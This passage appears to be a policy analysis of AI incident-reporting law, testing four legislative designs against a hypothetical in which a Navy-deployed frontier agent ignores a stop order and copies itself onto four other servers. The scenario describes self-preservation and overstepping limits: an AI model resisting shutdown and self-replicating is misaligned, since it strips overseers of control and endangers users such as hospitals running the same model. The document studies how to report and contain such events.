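Suppose the Navy uses a frontier model as an agent to manage repairs on a classified network. The agent ignores an order to stop and copies itself onto four other servers, and staff need six hours to remove it. Nobody is hurt and the damage is slight. The same model, with a few changes, also schedules maintenance for hospitals. A legislator wants the developer to report events like this.

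The first obstacle is that neither California nor New York would require a report, because nobody was hurt. That would be true even if the network belonged to a private business with no connection to national security. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, points out that an earlier federal draft dropped the requirement of actual harm. The July FRONTIER Act also treats "loss of control" as an incident even if nobody is injured.

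Dropping the harm requirement could bring many minor events under the law, since California's allegations against OpenAI suggest that such events may be common. A drafter could define loss of control as a model continuing to act after an authorised person has tried to stop it, and exempt cases that staff end within a few minutes inside a sealed test. The Navy case lasted six hours, so it would still be covered.

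With that definition in place, the four designs give different results.

| Design | Must the developer report? | Who learns of the escape? |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude national-security purposes, for models as well as systems | No | The Navy, and the developer if the Navy tells it |
| Exclude risk from lawful federal activity | Yes, if loss of control is a separate kind of incident | An ordinary regulator, which may be unable to receive the details |
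| Yield to conflicting contracts | Only if the Navy's contract allows it | Depends on the contract |
| Cover everything, with a protected channel | Yes | A cleared office |

Under the purpose exclusion, the developer may fix the hospital version voluntarily, but nobody can require it to report what happened. A narrower exclusion that covered only systems would leave the developer's duty in place, although the developer could still raise the European argument about competence.

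The risk exclusion works better than its critics might expect, because it doesn't apply to loss of control as long as the law lists that separately and doesn't define it in terms of catastrophic risk. The developer must then report loss of control but may have no lawful way to send the details, so it files two vague sentences.

If a contract clause governs incident reporting, the outcome depends on what a contracting officer wrote, perhaps three years earlier and without self-copying agents in mind. Under a notice rule, the regulator would at least know that the developer was withholding an incident report.

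The protected channel works best in this case, but only if the developer learns what happened. If the Navy keeps the logs and doesn't tell the developer, the developer's duty starts too late. Congress can fix this by requiring the agency to notify the developer's cleared staff within, say, 24 hours. California can't impose that duty on the Navy, which is the main reason to deal with classified deployments in federal law.

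The drafter would then restrict the classified report to cleared recipients, including a congressional committee, and require the office to prepare an unclassified warning within 30 days. The office could warn hospitals that the agent may copy itself after an order to stop, and explain how to prevent this, without mentioning the Navy. If the Navy's copies were still vulnerable, the office might have to delay the warning until the Navy had patched them. The statute should limit that delay and let only a senior official extend it, because the hospitals would be running the faulty model in the meantime.
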